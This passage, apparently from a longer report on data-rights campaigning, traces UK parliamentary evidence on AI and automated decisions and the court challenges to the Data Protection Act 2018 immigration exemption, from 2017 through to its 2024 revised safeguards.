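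He also said that benefits offices were replacing staff with chatbots and avatars, which vulnerable people and those with complex cases could not deal with when they tried to sort out a mistake. He gave no figures for this in the session, though Amnesty had sent the committee a written report on automation in social security.

Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, gave the example of Sarah Meredith, who needed a liver transplant. The health service used a score to decide who was offered one. According to Carlo, Meredith and her family had to find out through their own research that the score favoured older patients and that changing her other data would have made no difference. Ruiz used the case to explain indirect discrimination. The obstacle might be a patient's age or another fact that correlates with age, and the patient can't tell which.

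Afzal Khan, a Labour MP, asked how easily people could obtain redress. Ruiz answered that the situation was "not good at all", because people could hardly find out how organisations made decisions or even what data they used. He asked for specific new rights to information about decisions, which he had not done in his 2017 notes. He warned against using a human "as a rubber stamp" and wanted someone to examine the whole decision process in detail. He also wanted to start earlier, by involving the public in the design of systems and asking what services the money for them was replacing.

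He was openly unsure about having a single AI regulator. In 2017 he had opposed a new regulator for data privacy and suggested an expert body to support the existing regulators, with power to investigate requests from the public. Eight years later he still worried about "putting all our eggs in regulators". He pointed to the failure of water regulation, which had left him afraid to paddleboard in rivers, and to the huge staff that Ofcom, the communications regulator, needed for online safety.

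When the committee asked for his main recommendations, Ruiz named new protections, clear bans on some uses of AI, and action on commercial confidentiality. He said Britain was signing trade agreements that restrict access to source code to protect companies' intellectual property. In 2017 he had looked for ways to reconcile inspection with intellectual property rights, but by 2025 he treated the protection of those rights as one of the main obstacles. He did not repeat the call for complaints without a mandate, although Carlo told the same session that small campaign groups feared becoming "the regulators of last resort" through long and costly court cases.

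### The committee's report of September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions on 14 September 2026. It accepted the premise of Ruiz's 2017 argument when it found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. It asked for an AI Bill that would impose stricter duties on riskier systems, require prior approval for those most likely to harm human rights, and ban some uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, counted 20 formal recommendations and reported that the proposed bans include subliminal manipulation and software that infers emotions.

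Organisations using AI with significant effects on people would have to disclose this and provide a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". From this alone, Meredith would have learned that a score was in use, but not why hers was low.

The committee also wanted stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions. It said in the summary of its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement, which was Ruiz's point about rubber stamps. It was more confident than he was about a single regulator, and proposed an independent statutory body to set codes of practice, punish wrongdoing and receive the public's concerns about AI. Such a body could act on a tip-off from a campaign group, but the summary does not mention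 giving these groups a right to complain without a mandate.

The government had until 14 November to respond but had not done so by 1 December, when ORG, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and others wrote to the Prime Minister to ask for an AI Bill based on human rights. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) calls for binding duties on those who develop and use AI and for an independent regulator with the resources to enforce them.

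## The immigration exemption and the right to know

When Open Rights Group answered the government's call for views in spring 2017, it asked ministers not to widen the exemptions in the Data Protection Act 1998. It also wanted a full review of the existing exemptions, because Article 23 of the GDPR set a higher standard than the old EU directive. Article 23 requires a restriction to be necessary and proportionate, and the law creating it to contain "specific provisions" on matters such as its scope and the safeguards against abuse.

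ORG thought some British practices might fall short, such as the national security certificate, which let a minister exempt data from the 1998 Act by certifying that national security required it. ORG wanted independent judicial authorisation for these certificates. It also said the courts could now rule on whether an exemption was too broad or its safeguards ineffective. That September, ministers introduced a Bill with an immigration exemption, which the 1998 Act had not contained. ORG challenged the exemption in court in 2018, arguing that it was too broad and its safeguards ineffective.

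### What paragraph 4 removed

Paragraph 4 of Schedule 2, as Parliament passed it in 2018, applied to personal data used for "the maintenance of effective immigration control", or to investigate or detect activities that would undermine it. A controller could disregard certain data rights to the extent that respecting them "would be likely to prejudice" either purpose. Any controller could use the exemption, including a private landlord or an airline operating a removal flight. An organisation that passed data to the Home Office could withhold information to the same extent as the Home Office.

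The exemption covered these parts of the GDPR:

- **Articles 13 and 14:** the right to be told how an organisation will use your data, whether it collects the data from you or from somebody else.
- **Article 15:** the right to make a subject access request.
- **Article 17:** the right to have data erased.
- **Article 18:** the right to restrict the use of data, for example while you dispute its accuracy.
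- **Article 21:** the right to object to the use of data.
- **Article 5:** the general principles of data protection, but only so far as they correspond to the rights above.

The immigration exemption does not cover Article 22, as the High Court noted in *R (Open Rights Group and anr) v SSHD and anr* (2019). An applicant could therefore still challenge a solely automated decision. But if the applicant asked under Article 15 whether a computer had made the decision, the Home Office could refuse to answer if doing so would be likely to prejudice immigration control.

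In its undated reply to ministers, Open Rights Group (ORG) wrote that the right concerning automated decisions was the only one to survive the Bill's original wording, and that without access to the data a person's ability to object was "practically and essentially curtailed". The exemption might also have hidden the fact that a computer had decided, but this is an inference from the text, not a point ORG made. It holds only in part, because paragraph 4 did not remove the separate duty in section 14 to give written notice of automated decisions authorised by law. An applicant should have received that notice, but might not have been able to find out what data the computer had used. ORG's warning with the3million in December 2017, that the Home Office could use automated decision-making "without safeguards", was therefore too strong.

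The Home Office told the High Court that it did not make adverse decisions based solely on automated processing. It did profile travellers for patterns that might indicate abuse, and data on marriages for possible shams. Article 22 does not cover profiling that only informs an official's decision, so the people profiled would have to rely on their rights to restrict the profiling or object to it, and the exemption could remove both.

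### The joint briefing and the Home Office's defence

In their briefing for the Commons second reading, Open Rights Group and the3million argued mainly that the exemption would restrict access to justice. Immigration lawyers routinely use subject access requests to obtain their clients' files from the Home Office. Without the file, a lawyer may be unable to show that a refusal was based on a mistake. The two groups also predicted a "two-tier" system, in which EU citizens applying to stay after Brexit would have weaker data rights than British citizens. They objected that the exemption copied the exemptions for criminal cases, although most immigration procedures are administrative. They also thought it probably breached Article 23.

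By then the government had made two concessions in the Lords. It had restored the right to rectification, which lets people correct wrong data, and the right to portability, which lets them take their data to another provider. The briefing called these changes "cosmetic", with good reason. People cannot easily correct an entry they are not allowed to see, and portability generally does not apply to public authorities.

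Some of the briefing's broader claims do not match the Bill. The two groups told MPs that people in migration disputes would have no right to obtain their information from the Home Office, but the Bill removed that right only where the prejudice test was met. They also said that the Home Office could share data outside the EU "without restraint or safeguards". The exemption removed the right to be told about the safeguards for such transfers, but the Home Office still had to have them and keep data secure. The complaint about unequal treatment is better supported. The Bill did not mention nationality, and a British husband's data might well appear in his wife's file, but most people with an immigration file are migrants.

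The briefing also cited a "10% error rate in immigration status checks", a phrase the High Court repeated in 2019. The Court of Appeal explained in *The Open Rights Group v SSHD* (2021) that the figure measured something narrower. It came from a 2016 review for the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, which examined cases where a search of the Home Office database had identified somebody as a "disqualified person" who should be refused a bank account. The identification was wrong in 10% of those cases. If a bank checks 1,000 customers and the database flags 50, a 10% rate means five people are wrongly flagged, not 100. The review also found people whom the database should have flagged but had missed. The court also had evidence that 47% of appeals against Home Office immigration decisions succeeded in the second quarter of 2017, a figure more relevant to ORG's argument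 about lawyers.

Baroness Williams of Trafford, the Home Office minister, defended the exemption in the Lords with two examples. A suspected overstayer might disappear before officials could remove him if they had to reveal how they were tracking him. An applicant suspected of giving false information might abscond if he learned that officials were checking his claim with third parties. ORG replied that both had committed crimes if the suspicions were correct, and that the Bill already had an exemption for detecting crime.

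The Home Office had relied on the crime exemption in the 1998 Act for such cases. Its senior official for this policy, Alison Samedi, told the High Court that the government wanted to enforce immigration rules without "unnecessarily criminalising" people, and that people had better data rights under the GDPR than under the law enforcement rules. This is a fair answer to ORG, which had objected to treating migrants as criminals but was now recommending an exemption meant for criminals. The Home Office later gave a better example, of an applicant who reads a caseworker's notes and tailors her evidence to them but may not have committed any offence. But an exemption for that problem could have been much narrower, and Amnesty UK told the Commons committee on the Bill that ministers had misunderstood the limits of the one they proposed.

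### How the Home Office used it

According to Samedi's figures for the first year, caseworkers handled 18,332 subject access requests about the border and immigration system and relied on the exemption in 10,823 of them, or 59%. ORG put the share at up to 72% in its announcement *Immigration Exemption judged unlawful, excessive, wrong by Court of Appeal*.

These percentages count the responses in which officials withheld something, not the share of data they withheld. The Home Office reviewed a sample of 100 decisions and reported that most redactions were small. They mostly concerned the Warnings Index, a system for checking whether a person is of interest to the department or other public authorities. Officials did not want to confirm whether somebody was on the index, because either answer might help people evade border controls.

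Even a small redaction can prevent someone from correcting a serious error. Suppose the Home Office refuses a man permission to stay because the index wrongly links him to a namesake who once used false papers. His solicitor asks for the file and receives 200 pages with one line blacked out. He has a right to have wrong data corrected, but he does not know that this line is wrong. He could complain to the Information Commissioner or go to court, but only if he realises that officials have used an exemption. Samedi conceded in 2019 that the Home Office did not explicitly disclose this in its standard letter, and promised to change the letter.

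Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat peer who had opposed the exemption since 2017, told the Lords that solicitors had been unable to discover what the Home Office "thought it knew" about their clients (Hansard, *Tuesday 5th March 2024*, 2024).

### Four rulings on two versions

On the day of the Bill's last Commons debate, ORG and the3million threatened to go to court, as ITPro reported in *MPs urged to reject migrant clause in Data Protection Bill debate*. Jim Killock, ORG's executive director, spoke for the organisation. The two groups brought their claim on 24 August 2018, three months after royal assent. Their witness was Luke Piper, an immigration solicitor and legal adviser to the3million. There is no sign that Ruiz gave evidence or spoke for ORG in the case.

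Mr Justice Supperstone dismissed the claim in October 2019. He reasoned that the exemption did not itself interfere with anyone's rights. It allowed controllers to do so only if they could justify it in a particular case, and they had to show "a very significant and weighty chance" of prejudice. He thought that this test, together with the general requirements of necessity and proportionality, gave people enough protection. In his view, the safeguards did not have to be in paragraph 4 because they were elsewhere in the GDPR and the Act.

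The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision on 26 May 2021. Lord Justice Warby accepted that immigration control was an important public interest, but held that Article 23(2) requires "specific provisions" on the matters it lists. Paragraph 4 contained none, and neither did any other legislation. General duties to act proportionately were not enough, because they did not show that the legislature had considered how this exemption would affect people and what protection they needed. He found it unnecessary to decide the wider arguments, including whether the exemption was too broad.

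ORG had picked out this point in 2017, when it welcomed the requirement for specific provisions. The ruling still allowed the government to have an immigration exemption. The court gave ministers until 31 January 2022 to write a lawful one, and the old version stayed in force until then. The claimants had wanted the delay to cover only public bodies, but the court extended it to private ones too, partly because employers have legal duties to check immigration status (Wiggin's *Court of Appeal suspends declaration that the immigration exemption*).

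ORG had meanwhile taken its case to the European Commission, which was deciding whether British law protected personal data well enough to allow transfers from the EU. ORG's paper *The UK's Immigration Exemption in the Data Protection Act 2018* described the exemption's effect on British standards. In June 2021 the Commission approved the transfers but excluded data sent for immigration control. This exclusion was a much smaller loss than ORG and the3million had feared when they warned MPs that the exemption might endanger the whole arrangement.

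The government's second version of the exemption took effect on 31 January 2022. Only the Secretary of State could now use it, so landlords and airlines could not. Officials had to decide case by case whether to apply it, record their reasons and normally tell the person they had done so. But most of the detailed safeguards were in a separate policy document that officials only had to "have regard" to. Both the claimants and the Information Commissioner had warned that the draft would not comply with Article 23.

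In the High Court's *The3Million v Home Secretary* (2023), Mr Justice Saini agreed with the claimants that officials who must have regard to a policy may consider it and then do the opposite. He also found that the regulations neither required officials to weigh the applicant's interests against the prejudice to immigration control nor dealt with the risks to applicants' rights. But he held that the term "effective immigration control" was clear enough.

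The Home Office had told Saini that it would rarely need to withhold information. Yet in the first five months of the exemption's new version, it used the exemption in about 66% of its responses to subject access requests. Saini did not find that officials had abused it, but thought such extensive use made precise safeguards more important. Applicants were often vulnerable, short of money and unaware of their rights, so they depended on the Home Office to apply the exemption carefully.

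Ministers appealed and lost again in the Court of Appeal on 11 December 2023. Lord Justice Singh's main reason in *The3Million v SSHD* (2023) was that Parliament has to approve the safeguards. A minister can weaken safeguards in a policy document at any time without anyone's approval. He left open whether the regulations must set out the balancing test, and gave the government three months to try again.

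### The safeguards since March 2024

The third version came into force on 8 March 2024. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024*, the Secretary of State must now do the following:

- make a fresh decision each time, and a separate one for each data right that the Home Office wants to restrict;
- consider all the circumstances, including the person's vulnerability, human rights and any protection as a refugee or victim of trafficking;
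- use the exemption only if there is a "substantial risk" of prejudice which outweighs the risk to the person's interests, and if doing so is necessary and proportionate;
- record the decision and the reasons, and tell the person unless that might itself prejudice immigration control.

Before blacking out the line, an official must now consider what it means for the case of the man with the namesake. If the official gets this wrong, the man's solicitor can argue that the decision broke a binding rule. But the Home Office still makes the decision, and it may still keep its use of the exemption secret.

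Lord Sharpe of Epsom, the minister who presented the regulations to the Lords, said the previous version had "two technical deficiencies". The Information Commissioner was content with the new text but wanted the Home Office to train its staff to use it. Peers also supported it, but Baroness Hamwee was unimpressed by the official explanation for the lack of a full impact assessment. The explanation was that the regulations did not substantively alter the safeguards, and she said she had thought altering them "was the point".

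The same arguments might not work against other exemptions. ORG and the3million won because the UK GDPR ranked above the Data Protection Act where the two conflicted. The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act reversed that ranking from the end of 2023. Lord Clement-Jones, who relied on the law firm Bates Wells' *Clear evidence of falling data protection standards in the UK*, told the Lords that people could no longer use Article 23 to strike down the Data Protection Act's exemptions for crime, tax and other purposes. A pensioner asking for her pension records would therefore have fewer safeguards than an immigrant asking for his file. He said she might ask a court for an incompatibility order instead, but thought this remedy less certain.

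In January 2026 ORG turned to the use of AI in asylum decisions. An asylum seeker who wants to know how a program used their evidence may have to make a subject access request, which the Home Office can still restrict under paragraph 4.
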